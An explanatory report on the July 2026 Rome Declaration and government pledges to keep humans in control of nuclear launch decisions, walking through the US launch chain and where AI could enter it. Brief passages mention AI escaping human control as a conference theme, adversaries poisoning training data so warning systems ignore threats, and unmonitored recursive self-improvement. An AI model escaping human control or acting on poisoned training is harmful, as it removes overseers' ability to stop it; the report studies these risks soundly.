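# The July 2026 Rome Declaration and what governments have said about human control of nuclear launch decisions

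## How is a nuclear launch decided, and where could AI enter?

Nine states have nuclear weapons. The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) recognises five of them as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving. Each state needs a way to learn of an attack, inform its leader and get a launch order to its forces. Specialists use the term nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) for the people, sensors, computers and links that do this.

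AI could take over some of the work in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and governments and outside groups disagree about how much it should. In July 2026 more than 200 Nobel laureates, scientists, religious leaders and former heads of state met at Castel Gandolfo, the papal estate near Rome, and adopted the Rome Declaration. They declared that no automated system should make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon, and they asked for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command.

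Governments had already taken positions on AI and nuclear weapons before the Rome Declaration. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). These positions apply to different parts of the launch process and differ in legal force.

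### The launch chain in the United States

The United States has the best-documented launch process of the nine nuclear-armed states. *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces*, a Congressional Research Service report, explains that only the president can authorise the use of US nuclear weapons. Military leaders can advise the president, but they must then transmit and carry out the order. Neither they nor Congress can overrule it.

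That one person relies on a large amount of equipment. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites an estimate of 250 ground, space and airborne systems in American NC3, and puts the cost of sustaining and modernising them at $154 billion from 2025 through 2034. The Pentagon is now replacing many of these systems, which is one reason the question of AI has become pressing.

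Suppose another country fires long-range missiles at the United States. Infrared satellites detect the launches, and ground radars track the missiles. A warning system then combines the data so that officers can judge whether an attack is under way. It uses two independent sources that work on different physical principles, typically radar and infrared, because a fault or stray reflection that causes a false reading in one is unlikely to cause a false reading in the other.

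Software already does part of this work. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes early-warning systems as "semi-automated", with human operators still interpreting what comes in. How much AI would change depends on what "AI" means. Older automation follows rules that engineers wrote, such as one that counts an object above a certain speed on a certain kind of path as a possible missile. Anyone with access to the code can find out why the alarm went off. Developers train newer systems by showing them many examples. The system adjusts itself until it sorts the examples well, and nobody writes down the rule it ends up applying.

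Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, use the term "AI in NC3" only for trained systems of this kind. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) defines AI far more broadly, as any computing technique that solves complex problems that once only human thought could solve. The definition affects what any promise about "AI" covers. A ban that used the narrow definition would not cover a rule-based machine that fired missiles by itself. Russia's Cold War-era Perimeter system, which was designed to get a retaliatory order through even if an attack had killed the leadership, did not need a trained model.

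Trained systems could be used in detection and assessment. Agahi reports that in 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. Other software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or look for odd patterns in sensor readings that suggest a sensor is broken. Detecting broken sensors would be useful because technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms.

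Nobody has ever recorded a real nuclear missile attack, so developers have to train and test AI systems on simulations, exercises and ordinary launches. RSIS's analysts point out that a system that does well in simulation may struggle in actual operations. An adversary who tampered with the training data could also teach it to ignore particular threats. Even better sensors could not by themselves distinguish a test from an attack. China tested a missile over the Pacific in July 2026, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). A satellite can detect the heat of such a launch, but judging its purpose depends partly on politics, and Agahi doubts that AI systems have the political and military context to do so.

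If the warning looks serious, the president joins an emergency conference. The defence secretary and senior officers, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, describe the possible attack and explain the options. An aide who is always close by carries the "football", a case that reportedly includes a book of prepared war plans. The president can pick one of these or, if time allows, ask Strategic Command, which commands nuclear operations, to draw up another. AI could summarise the evidence for this conference, predict how an adversary would respond to each option, or rank the options. Software that sorts information or proposes choices but leaves the decision to a person is called a decision-support system. AI could shape the decision more at this stage than at any other without formally making it, because a president with only a few minutes will probably consider only the options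 presented.

The president then decides whether to launch. To order a launch, he proves his identity to officers at the Pentagon with codes from a card known as the "biscuit". Very simple machinery can check the codes, so this step needs no AI. The Rome Declaration's signatories want to rule out replacing the president's choice with a computer's output. No technical barrier prevents this, since even a crude program could be wired to issue an order.

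The order goes out to bombers, submarines and missile silos through links such as hardened satellites and relay aircraft. AI could help by spotting intruders in the network or by finding a working route when an attack has cut others. Crews then carry out the order. AI could assist them without replacing them, for example by improving targeting, but automating their part would remove the last people in the chain. Congress addressed that possibility in the defence act for fiscal year 2025, which includes a policy statement that AI should not compromise "the principle requiring positive human actions in execution" of a president's decision.

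All of this has to happen quickly if the United States is to launch before the enemy's missiles arrive. The Congressional Research Service gives a flight time of around 30 minutes for missiles from Russian territory, and about half that for missiles from submarines close to the American coast. Detection, assessment, the conference, sending the order and launching all take up part of that time. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than 10 minutes to take in the information, review the options and decide. A faster warning system could give the president more time to think, or it could just lead people to expect everyone to act faster.

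A launch decision can also begin without a warning of attack. The United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and a president could order a strike in the middle of a conventional war, with no incoming missiles forcing a quick decision. The detection system would then matter much less, and AI would enter mainly through the intelligence reports that persuaded the president a strike was necessary.

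### What the common terms refer to

*Human in the loop* describes a process that cannot go forward without a person's action. The launch chain has several such actions, by the officers who assess the warning, the president, the staff who check the codes, and the crews. The phrase alone does not specify which of these must remain human. It would literally apply to a system in which a computer chose to launch and a lieutenant had to turn a key. The people further down the chain must obey legal orders, so they do not provide a second opinion on whether to launch. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about an order's legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

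Engineers also speak of a human *on* the loop, who watches an automated process and can stop it. This is a weaker safeguard because the process continues if the person does nothing.

*Human control over the decision* means that a person chooses whether to use nuclear weapons. This is a firmer requirement than "in the loop", but a narrower one, because it covers only that step in the chain and does not limit the use of machines in detection, assessment or the preparation of options.

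*Meaningful human control* is an attempt to close that gap. It is usually understood to mean that the person deciding has the information, time and authority to decide otherwise, so everything leading up to the decision matters too. No official text on nuclear weapons defines the term. Diplomats have argued over it for years in talks on autonomous conventional weapons. Bruun and colleagues recount that some states believe the laws of war require meaningful human control, while others say the human involvement needed depends on the context. On nuclear decisions, Isabelle Williams writes in Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that it is unclear what would count as meaningful control if leaders rely on AI-generated assessments, or if AI has shortened the timeline so much that they need AI to keep up.

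*Launch on warning* means firing after sensors report an attack but before the incoming weapons land. Every step from detection to launch must fit within the weapons' flight time, and the president acts on sensor data alone, before any explosion has confirmed the attack. American forces stand ready to do this, but a president doesn't have to order it, as defenders of the posture stress in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War*. Bombers can take off early and submarines at sea would probably survive a first strike, so a president can wait. The damage a wrong machine assessment could do depends a good deal on whether leaders choose to wait.

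### What is public about AI in NC3 today

American officials have described how they intend to use AI. General Anthony Cotton, while he led Strategic Command, said that it would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" and would keep a human in the loop. His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, has taken a similar position. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports him as saying that AI will not replace humans for key decisions but will support those decisions and help intelligence analysts notice signs of change earlier. He adds that the United States is "not where we need to be yet" in deploying new technologies.

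Outside analysts also describe a slow start. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, the defence analysts Scharre and Depp (2026) write that AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. They mention some progress in NC3 cybersecurity, but see the department focusing on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Williams is more alarmed and writes that AI is already beginning to enter parts of the nuclear enterprise. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because she counts intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and the wider information environment, and many of her examples come from conventional wars in Ukraine and Iran. Neither account identifies a trained system now in service that judges whether the United States is under nuclear attack.

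One recent project shows how hard it can be to say where NC3 ends. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, was inviting bids for its *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, software to combine radar feeds, satellite imagery and classified intelligence reports into one picture of space and missile threats. New data should reach the display within five seconds, ideally two. Alerts must carry confidence scores and be usable with an analyst in the loop, with a human on the loop, or in a fully automated mode. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) presents the software as a tool for missile defence, where interceptors have seconds to react and automation makes sense. But it would process the same kinds of data that nuclear warning depends on, and its output could reach the officers who judge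 whether an attack is under way.

Shanahan (2026), a retired Air Force lieutenant general who led the Pentagon's AI centre, worries most about this kind of spillover in *Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations*. He separates nuclear command and control, the exercise of authority over the forces, from NC3, which he defines as the hardware and software that make it possible. AI can affect both. He thinks the most consequential risks may come from AI that changes what commanders believe and how fast they act, much of it in conventional systems outside NC3, rather than from giving AI authority over the weapons. If he is right, a rule that covers only NC3 equipment would miss a large part of the problem.

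Even less is public about the other nuclear-armed states. In the Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), Sameer Patil and Rahul Rawat write that states keep the status of such work opaque to preserve an advantage over rivals. The paper reproduces a comparison of American, Chinese and Russian sources by Alice Saltini of the European Leadership Network, a think tank. All three sets of sources discuss AI for early warning and decision support, and the Russian sources also discuss using it to plan retaliation. These discussions are evidence of interest but don't establish that any of the three states has deployed such systems. Patil and Rawat see little indication that India will shift toward automation in the short to medium term.

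### Statements, resolutions and treaties

A leaders' statement or a national policy is a political commitment. Other governments use it to judge what to expect and lose trust if it is broken, but normally no court could enforce it and the next leader can drop it. Biden left office two months after his agreement with Xi. In one of the rare exceptions, the International Court of Justice in 1974 held France to its public statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because the judges concluded that France had intended to bind itself. Few governments word their promises about AI so that a court could read them as binding.

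Diplomats vote on a draft disarmament resolution first in the UN General Assembly's First Committee and then in the full Assembly. Governments can put their reasons on record in an explanation of vote. Resolution 80/23 is a recommendation and doesn't legally bind any state, including those that voted for it. Mennesson and Harjani think it still matters because it creates expectations about responsible conduct. They take the opposition of several nuclear-armed states as a sign that those states saw this too and wanted to guard against such expectations.

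A treaty is binding, but only on the states that formally consent to it. In the United States, consent normally requires the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. Treaties can include inspections, which statements seldom do. They can also end. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor, as Perry World House notes. A treaty can also be in force without binding the states it most concerns. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons outlaws the weapons for its parties, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined it.

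## What does the Rome Declaration say, and who adopted it?

The Rome Declaration, whose full title is *Humanity at the Threshold: A Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, is an appeal by private individuals, so it has less formal weight than even a leaders' statement. Much of it consists of demands unrelated to launch decisions, on AI development, education and the abolition of nuclear weapons. Only a few sentences cover AI in nuclear command, and some news reports garbled them.

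### From Chicago to Castel Gandolfo

In July 2025, on the eightieth anniversary of the first atomic test, about 20 Nobel laureates and 60 nuclear experts met at the University of Chicago as the Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War. *The Nobel Laureate Assembly Declaration for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025) lists steps for governments, such as continuing the halt to nuclear test explosions and negotiating a successor to New START. In the declaration's one paragraph on AI, the assembly asked all states to talk more about the technology's military implications. It also asked nuclear-armed states for "meaningful and enhanced human control and oversight" of their command systems, and for more time for leaders to judge whether their information was reliable.

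The Chicago group asked for a "two-person rule" under which at least two people would take part in any decision to use nuclear force, arguing that humans are fallible too. The Rome participants left this out a year later. In the United States, such a rule would probably end the president's sole authority to order a launch, which a promise of human control would not change. The Chicago group didn't ask for a treaty on AI, and it didn't object to all uses of AI in nuclear matters. According to UChicago News, its members wanted AI to help satellites check for secret nuclear tests.

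Pope Leo XIV supplied much of the vocabulary for the next meeting. On 15 May 2026 he signed *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a letter in which a pope sets out Church teaching) on protecting the human person in the age of AI. Ten days later he presented it in person, in an address the Holy See Press Office published as *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). He said that AI "needs to be disarmed", and that he had deliberately chosen a strong word. He meant that people should free AI from "logics that turn it into an instrument of domination, exclusion and death". His examples included algorithms that use biased data to block people's access to health care or jobs, as well as autonomous weapons that hardly anyone can govern. He compared disarming AI with nuclear disarmament, for which the Church has long worked.

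In *Rom*, a background report for the Austrian Catholic news agency Kathpress, Bartonitschek quotes Leo's encyclical as saying that it is not permissible to entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems. That rule would prohibit a drone from picking its own human target as well as a computer from launching a missile. The Rome Declaration rules out machine decisions only for nuclear launches, so Bartonitschek is wrong to add that it now contains the same rule. The declaration does not mention autonomous weapons, even though the working title in Independent Catholic News' *World experts to discuss peace and AI at Castel Gandolfo* had included "Nuclear and Autonomous Weapons".

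### Who took part

The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War met from 14 to 16 July 2026. According to Peace and Health Blog's *Global Nobel Laureates call for the abolition of nuclear weapons* (2026), the Chicago assembly initiated the meeting together with International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), a doctors' movement that won the 1985 Nobel Peace Prize. The Vatican hosted the first two days at Borgo Laudato Si', in the papal gardens at Castel Gandolfo. On the third day, the participants moved to Rome's city hall on the Capitoline Hill for the signing.

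The physics laureates Brian Schmidt and David Gross signed the Chicago declaration and also came to Rome. Catholic Review reports that Cardinal Silvano Tomasi took part in Chicago too. Catholic Culture's *Nobel laureates, Catholic prelates adopt Rome Declaration* identifies him as a retired Vatican diplomat. He heads the Domus Communis Foundation, which served as the Rome assembly's secretariat. Other backers included Pugwash, a scientists' movement against nuclear weapons, and the Buddhist organisation Soka Gakkai International.

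More than 200 people attended. Diocese of Hallam's *World leaders, Nobel laureates, AI experts to gather at Borgo Laudato si'* and other previews said 30 Nobel laureates would attend, but Aleteia's *Nobel laureates call for end of AI-assisted nuclear arms race* (2026) counts 30 "Nobel Laureates and Nobel-laureate organizations", so there were probably fewer than 30 individual laureates. Former leaders included Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia and Muhammad Yunus, who had led Bangladesh's interim government. The organisers' list of universities included Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua in Beijing.

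About 20 participants came from the AI field, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies that build the most advanced models. De Carvalho (2026) reports in *Nobel laureates, experts discuss nuclear war and AI at Borgo Laudato Si* that researchers from DeepMind and the Anthropic Institute gave talks on the first day, when one of the themes was AI escaping human control. The participants went on to make demands of such companies, but the employees' presence did not commit their employers to anything.

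Working groups discussed the text behind closed doors. Toni Erskine, a professor of international relations, belonged to one on world governance that considered, among other things, the prospects for talks between the United States, Russia and China, according to ANU's *Professor Toni Erskine speaks at Global Nobel Laureates Assembly* (2026). Some of the wording predates those discussions. The final preamble repeats word for word a sentence about "embarking on an equally dangerous AI race" from the organisers' preparatory papers, which Clarke (2026) quotes in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*.

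Reports disagree about who signed. Adibuah reports in *Echoing Pope Leo XIV, experts sign Rome declaration* that more than 200 people signed. ANU reports that the laureates present signed, and Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin (2026), in *AI for peace*, put their number at "over a dozen". The smaller figure fits better with the document's heading, which describes it as adopted by the assembly's participants. Most likely, the whole assembly adopted the text and the laureates then signed it at a ceremony. Anyone else can now add their name through the assembly's web page, *Sign the Rome Declaration on AI & Nuclear Weapons*.

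### What the participants asked of AI developers

Two versions of the declaration are in circulation, with the same six principles and small differences in wording. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists hosts one, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026). The other, The Elders' *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), comes from the group of former leaders to which Santos belongs. The Elders' version is probably later, since it corrects a misspelling of the encyclical's title.

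In the first principle, the participants describe AI as an arena of strategic competition, as nuclear weapons were before it. They ask governments and developers to share AI's benefits and to hold back from its "most destabilizing applications", which they don't list. The fifth principle covers education and giving young people a part in dealing with these threats.

The second and fourth principles contain the demands on the AI industry. Developers should publish the principles that guide their models' behaviour and accept legal liability if the models depart from them. Because liability would depend on a company's own commitments, a company that made few would face little legal risk. The participants also set a general requirement that AI serve humanity's interests, including international law and human rights, but they attach no liability to it.

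The Rome Declaration also calls for limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same. No organisation should start a fully automated process of this kind, and no government should allow one, without the means to monitor and stop it. A developer with those means would be free to go ahead. Aleteia's summary overstates this as a ban on any fully automated AI that people cannot monitor or halt. Clarke reports that more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders raised a similar concern on 29 July. In a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", they warned that they "could be close to automating AI research" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace.

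The declaration's boldest request is for a "coordinated slowdown of frontier AI development". The participants call on governments, companies and international organisations to "enable" a slowdown by setting up shared verification and evaluations. They do not ask any company or country to slow down alone, or before those mechanisms exist.

### AI in nuclear command

The preamble states as fact that AI in nuclear systems "leaves little time for, or even replaces, human judgement in a crisis". The present tense is hard to justify, because little is publicly known about the use of AI in nuclear warning, and even less about AI replacing a president's judgement. The claim is much more plausible as a warning about where current projects could lead.

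The participants set out what they want done about it in the third principle, which begins with the rule that no automated system should make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon. They wrote "automated system" rather than "AI", so the sentence also covers a machine that follows fixed rules, such as a fully automatic version of Russia's Perimeter system. They allowed no exceptions, not even for retaliation after an attack has killed a country's leaders.

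Because the sentence covers only the "final" decision, software could still raise the alarm, judge the attack to be real and recommend a strike, as long as a person then made the decision. The sentence also doesn't specify which person that should be. Global Issues' *From Castel Gandolfo to Campidoglio* (2026) reports that Agnès Callamard, the head of Amnesty International, warned at the meeting that growing dependence on automated systems profoundly changes military operations even when a human officially keeps the final decision.

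The participants then make the declaration's most ambitious but also vaguest statement on AI and nuclear weapons. They call for a treaty that would forbid "the reckless integration of artificial intelligence" in states' nuclear command, control and launch systems, in order to maintain "meaningful human control".

The word "reckless" implies that a state could still integrate AI into nuclear command if it did so with care. The participants don't define recklessness. In criminal law, it usually means knowingly taking a serious risk without good reason. Under a treaty based on that definition, a state's compliance would depend on how it integrated AI, for example whether it had properly tested a missile-tracking program and kept an independent sensor to check the results. The same program could then be lawful in one country and unlawful in another. The sentence is also compatible with a very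 different treaty, one that lists forbidden uses.

"Meaningful human control" suggests a stricter reading. As the term is usually understood, a treaty based on it could also restrict decision-support systems. For example, software might give a president one recommended strike and a summary that nobody has time to check. The first sentence would permit this because the president would still make the final decision, but the control would hardly be meaningful. Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* reports that the question of how to define the term came up repeatedly in the discussions, but the declaration does not define it.

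The list of systems is also open to argument. It includes command, control and launch, but not communications or early warning. Many specialists would count warning sensors as part of command and control anyway, but a government that wanted to use AI in its radars without restriction could cite the wording and disagree. And because this sentence uses "artificial intelligence" where the first uses "automated system", a state could argue that the treaty doesn't cover rule-based warning software.

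Some press coverage merged the two sentences. Bartonitschek writes, citing Cardinal Baldassare Reina, the vicar general of Rome, that the signatories undertook to prevent AI from authorising the use of nuclear weapons or activating them autonomously. The signatories stated a principle about the launch decision and separately asked governments for a treaty about integration, but they made no such commitment. The treaty would surely forbid a machine that launches weapons by itself. It would also apply to AI that never launches anything, if a state had recklessly built it into the systems on which a decision depends, but it would not restrict careful uses. Calling the clause a ban on autonomous launch therefore makes it sound both narrower and more absolute than it is.

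Reina's speech at the signing may have added to the confusion. Lubov (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureates sign Rome Declaration on Nuclear Weapons and AI* that he called the declaration a reminder that no machine or algorithm can be "at the center of decisions" on which humanity's survival depends. Other outlets repeated the line, but it is not in the declaration and would rule out far more than the declaration does. For example, a system that assessed an incoming attack for a president with a few minutes to act would be at the centre of the decision by any ordinary standard.

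The remaining sentences about nuclear issues in this principle concern AI as a threat from outside. The participants say that "we must prevent" the malicious use of AI in cyber operations and in attacks on "critical nuclear infrastructure". They don't say who "we" are, or whether the infrastructure includes power stations as well as weapons. The concern is sound, because a state could keep AI out of its own command system and still face an adversary who used AI to break into it. In the sixth principle, the participants make a firmer demand, that states should prevent cyber operations against nuclear command, control and communications, whether or not the operations are malicious or involve AI.

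The Rome Declaration also says that nuclear states "must engage in fail-safe reviews". In a fail-safe review, a state examines how its own nuclear forces could be used by accident, error or intrusion, and how to prevent it. The declaration calls for these reviews specifically to make the forces less vulnerable to "unauthorized control or manipulation by AI". A government could carry out such a review in secret, without waiting for rivals to agree to a treaty.

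### Alert levels, decision time and elimination

In the sixth principle, which is the longest and does not mention AI, the participants call for governments to negotiate in good faith on permanently eliminating nuclear weapons, with verification and "within an agreed and time-bound framework". They set no date, so the negotiating states would have to agree on one. The reference to good faith echoes Article VI of the NPT, in which the parties already promised to pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament. The participants also want to strengthen the norms in the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), but they do not tell states to join it.

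The Rome Declaration took a harder line than the 2025 assembly in Chicago, which conceded that fear of nuclear war had helped to preserve some stability but called permanent dependence on it a reckless gamble. The participants in Rome rejected "the belief that lasting security can be built on fear". The Bulletin's copy of the declaration says that nuclear nations should "strengthen strategic stability", but the Elders' copy lacks those words. In deterrence theory, strategic stability is a situation in which neither side gains by striking first. Someone may have removed the phrase because it suggested that nuclear deterrence could be made to work, but nobody has explained the change.

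The participants say that, until nuclear weapons are abolished, states should lower alert levels, extend decision time and "move away from launch-on-warning and prompt-retaliatory postures". Lowering alert levels means that forces would need longer to fire, for example because crews would first have to attach warheads to missiles. "Prompt-retaliatory" is broader than "launch-on-warning" because it also covers a state that plans to retaliate within minutes of the first explosion but would never fire on a warning alone.

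Giving up launch on warning would itself give leaders more time to decide, and so more time to discover that an alarm was false, whether it came from a faulty radar or a badly trained AI system. That would arguably protect against machine error better than any rule about AI. Military planners who support prompt launch reply that a force that cannot fire quickly might invite a first strike, and that two rivals rushing to restore their readiness in a crisis could frighten each other into war. The Rome Declaration does not answer these objections, but its wording is cautious. It says states should "move away from" these postures but sets no deadline, and it asks for doctrines that make first use less likely, not for a promise never to strike first.

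Some of the organisers think that abolition is the only real answer. Ruth Mitchell, who chairs IPPNW's board, said after the meeting that the integration of AI and nuclear weapons was well under way and, "since that process cannot be reversed, we must eliminate nuclear weapons". Her argument is hard to reconcile with the treaty proposal, because a treaty against reckless integration is worth negotiating only if governments can still choose how they use AI and can undo a bad choice. The declaration is compatible with both views because the participants did not rank their demands.

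### Binding on nobody

No government was a party to the declaration. The text creates no legal duties, even for its signatories, and has no procedure for states to join. The Diocese of Hallam said in a preview that "representatives from 30 countries" would attend, but there is no indication that they spoke for governments. The Austrian disarmament diplomat Alexander Kmentt sat on a panel about the moral challenges of AI and war, but this did not make Austria a supporter of the text. Rome's mayor, Roberto Gualtieri, presided over the signing as the host.

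The Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, conducts diplomacy and joins treaties as a state does, but it does not appear as a party to the declaration. The declaration is the work of the assembly's participants. The Holy See lent the assembly its gardens, and several senior cardinals spoke. The pope's encyclical inspired the event, and he was staying at Castel Gandolfo that month, although Adibuah does not say he attended the sessions.

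The Holy See has taken positions in its own name. Peace and Health Blog notes that the Holy See was the first state to join the TPNW, so it has a legal obligation never to possess nuclear weapons or help anyone get them. Its diplomats, including Tomasi, have pressed for limits in UN talks on autonomous weapons since 2014. Leo's encyclical and his address in May carry the authority of the head of the Church, but they are moral teaching, and the passages that drew attention don't mention a treaty on AI in nuclear command. The Holy See did not vote on resolution 80/23 because, as a UN observer, it cannot vote in the General Assembly.

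### Reactions

Most of the published reactions came from people who had attended. Schmidt thought that bringing the different groups together had "clarified the risk". He also valued the venue, and Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026) quotes him as saying that he might reach a million people while the pope can reach two billion. Gross said that the suggestions were simple and that everyone had heard them before. Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, who did not attend, called the declaration "a useful starting point" whose value would depend on what governments and developers did next.

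No government is known to have responded as of early December 2026. The evidence that none has is thin, since ministries sometimes answer such appeals in letters or speeches that get no coverage. But in September, Clarke reported reactions from scientists and analysts in the specialist magazine *Arms Control Today*, and none from any government. Romano Prodi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Commission, had told the assembly to expect difficulties. He thought the growing rivalry between the United States and China would make genuine international regulation considerably harder.

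## What have the United States, Britain and France promised?

Four years before the Rome Declaration, the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep people in control of the steps that lead up to a nuclear decision and the steps that carry it out. This covers more of the launch process than the declaration's sentence about the "final decision". The three governments have repeated the pledge several times since, but two later international texts on military AI leave it out. No government is known to have responded to the declaration itself.

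### The two texts of 2022

The United States, Britain and France first made their promise jointly, in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper for that year's conference to review the NPT. The paper listed measures to reduce the risk of nuclear war, including keeping "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on nuclear use. The three governments called this long-standing policy, so they were not announcing a change.

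The Biden administration made a similar promise in its own nuclear strategy that October. The U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) promises to keep a human "in the loop" in every action "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The promise comes at the end of a paragraph about accidental and unauthorised launches. Just before it, the review says that the United States can launch while an attack is under way but does not rely on doing so, because its forces can absorb a first strike and still respond.

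Neither pledge mentions AI, so both cover old rule-based programs as well as trained models. No government can avoid its commitment by arguing about what counts as AI.

The American phrase "in the loop" requires only that a person act. The other version's "control and involvement" is vaguer, though "control" suggests that the person can change the outcome. The Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, reports in its fact sheet *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* that the Pentagon's 2012 definition requires a human operator to select specific targets and authorise attacks on them. That definition works for a drone but is hard to apply to a warning centre, where officers judge sensor data rather than attack targets. The association finds no agreed definitions or guidelines for the use of AI in nuclear operations.

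### What "informing and executing" adds

If a promise covers only the decision to launch, machines could still handle the rest of the launch chain. Software could send its assessment of an attack straight to the president without an officer checking it, and machines could then pass on the order and fire the missiles.

The 2022 wording rules this out. "Informing" covers the work before the decision, such as assessing a warning, briefing the president and preparing options. "Executing" covers the work after it, when staff send the order and crews carry it out. A government that keeps the pledge needs people involved in both stages.

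How many people the pledge requires, and where, depends on which actions count as "critical". Early-warning systems already process raw sensor data automatically, so the three governments can't have meant that a person must approve every step. But software that filters out false missile tracks before an officer sees them could also discard a real one, and then the president might never hear of the attack. That filtering seems critical, but a government could call it routine signal processing, and the pledge comes with no list of critical actions.

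The pledge also sets no standard for how well the person must be able to do the job. An officer with thirty seconds to confirm a computer's assessment, and no other source to check it against, would still count as a human in the loop. The joint working paper partly makes up for this by also promising leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action" in a crisis. Together, the two promises come fairly close to what people usually mean by meaningful human control. But the promise of time is for leaders, and the officers who brief them may have to work much faster.

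The three governments also wrote that they "continue to" provide this time, which implies that they think current arrangements are good enough. The U.S. Department of Defense, which wrote the American pledge, took the same view in its review, saying that the president would have time for full deliberation in the most plausible scenarios. It also opposed one of the main changes that the Rome participants later asked for, taking land-based missiles further off alert, partly because doing so could tempt an enemy to attack.

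Read very literally, the joint wording covers the actions that inform and execute a decision but does not state that a human makes the decision. The American version avoids this gap by referring to the president. There is little sign that anyone takes the gap seriously. Nordot reported that Paul Dean, then a State Department arms control official, told reporters in 2024 that "we would never defer a decision on nuclear employment to AI". He said the United States had made this commitment publicly with Britain and France, and he invited China and Russia to do the same.

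### The British and French statements

A few weeks before the joint paper, Britain made its own promise in its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy of June 2022, which the Arms Control Association quotes. It promised to ensure that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" and encouraged the other nuclear-weapon states to make similar commitments.

Unlike the joint wording, the British sentence mentions AI. The promise holds "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", which leaves the government free to put AI into those systems. The word "political" implies that control belongs to elected leaders, so a system in which a computer chose to launch and a naval officer approved would break the promise. However, the sentence leaves open how much of the warning and planning work humans must do. The joint paper, to which Britain is also committed,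 is stronger on that point.

France has mostly relied on the joint wording. The Arms Control Association's list of French commitments includes no separate national wording. France's report to the 2026 NPT conference cited the 2022 pledge under a heading about control over nuclear weapons and the decision to use them, which at least shows that the French government still considers the pledge to be in force.

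### The US declaration on military AI

In February 2023 the Biden administration tried to turn the pledge into a wider norm. At a summit in The Hague, it unveiled a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of legally non-binding guidelines for other states to adopt. Its sentence on nuclear weapons was almost identical to the one in the joint paper, except that it applied to states in general. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* described this sentence as a "cardinal proposal" of the text.

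No other country publicly signed this version, according to *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (Depp, 2024). The administration negotiated changes and released a new text in November 2023. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) counts 32 endorsing states on 1 November. Three weeks later there were 47, the Pentagon's news service reported in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023). By the following March more than 50 states had endorsed the text, including Britain, Japan and Australia but not China or Russia. Depp wrote that India, Pakistan and Israel had not signed either.

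The November text left out the nuclear sentence. Steene and Jenks, two Pentagon advisers, reproduce the text in full, and none of its ten measures mentions nuclear weapons. Depp says the sentence was removed because many of the signatories did not want to legitimise nuclear weapons by agreeing to constrain them. He doesn't name these states or give a source, but the explanation is plausible, because a government that wants to abolish nuclear weapons may not want to sign a statement about how to decide on using them.

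The nuclear-armed states were probably not responsible for removing the sentence, since the United States had proposed it and Britain had already made the same promise. Depp thought the change would make little difference to American policy because the Nuclear Posture Review still applied. He still regretted the change because the sentence might have bound other countries, and he suggested raising the issue in the regular talks among the five nuclear-weapon states that the NPT recognises.

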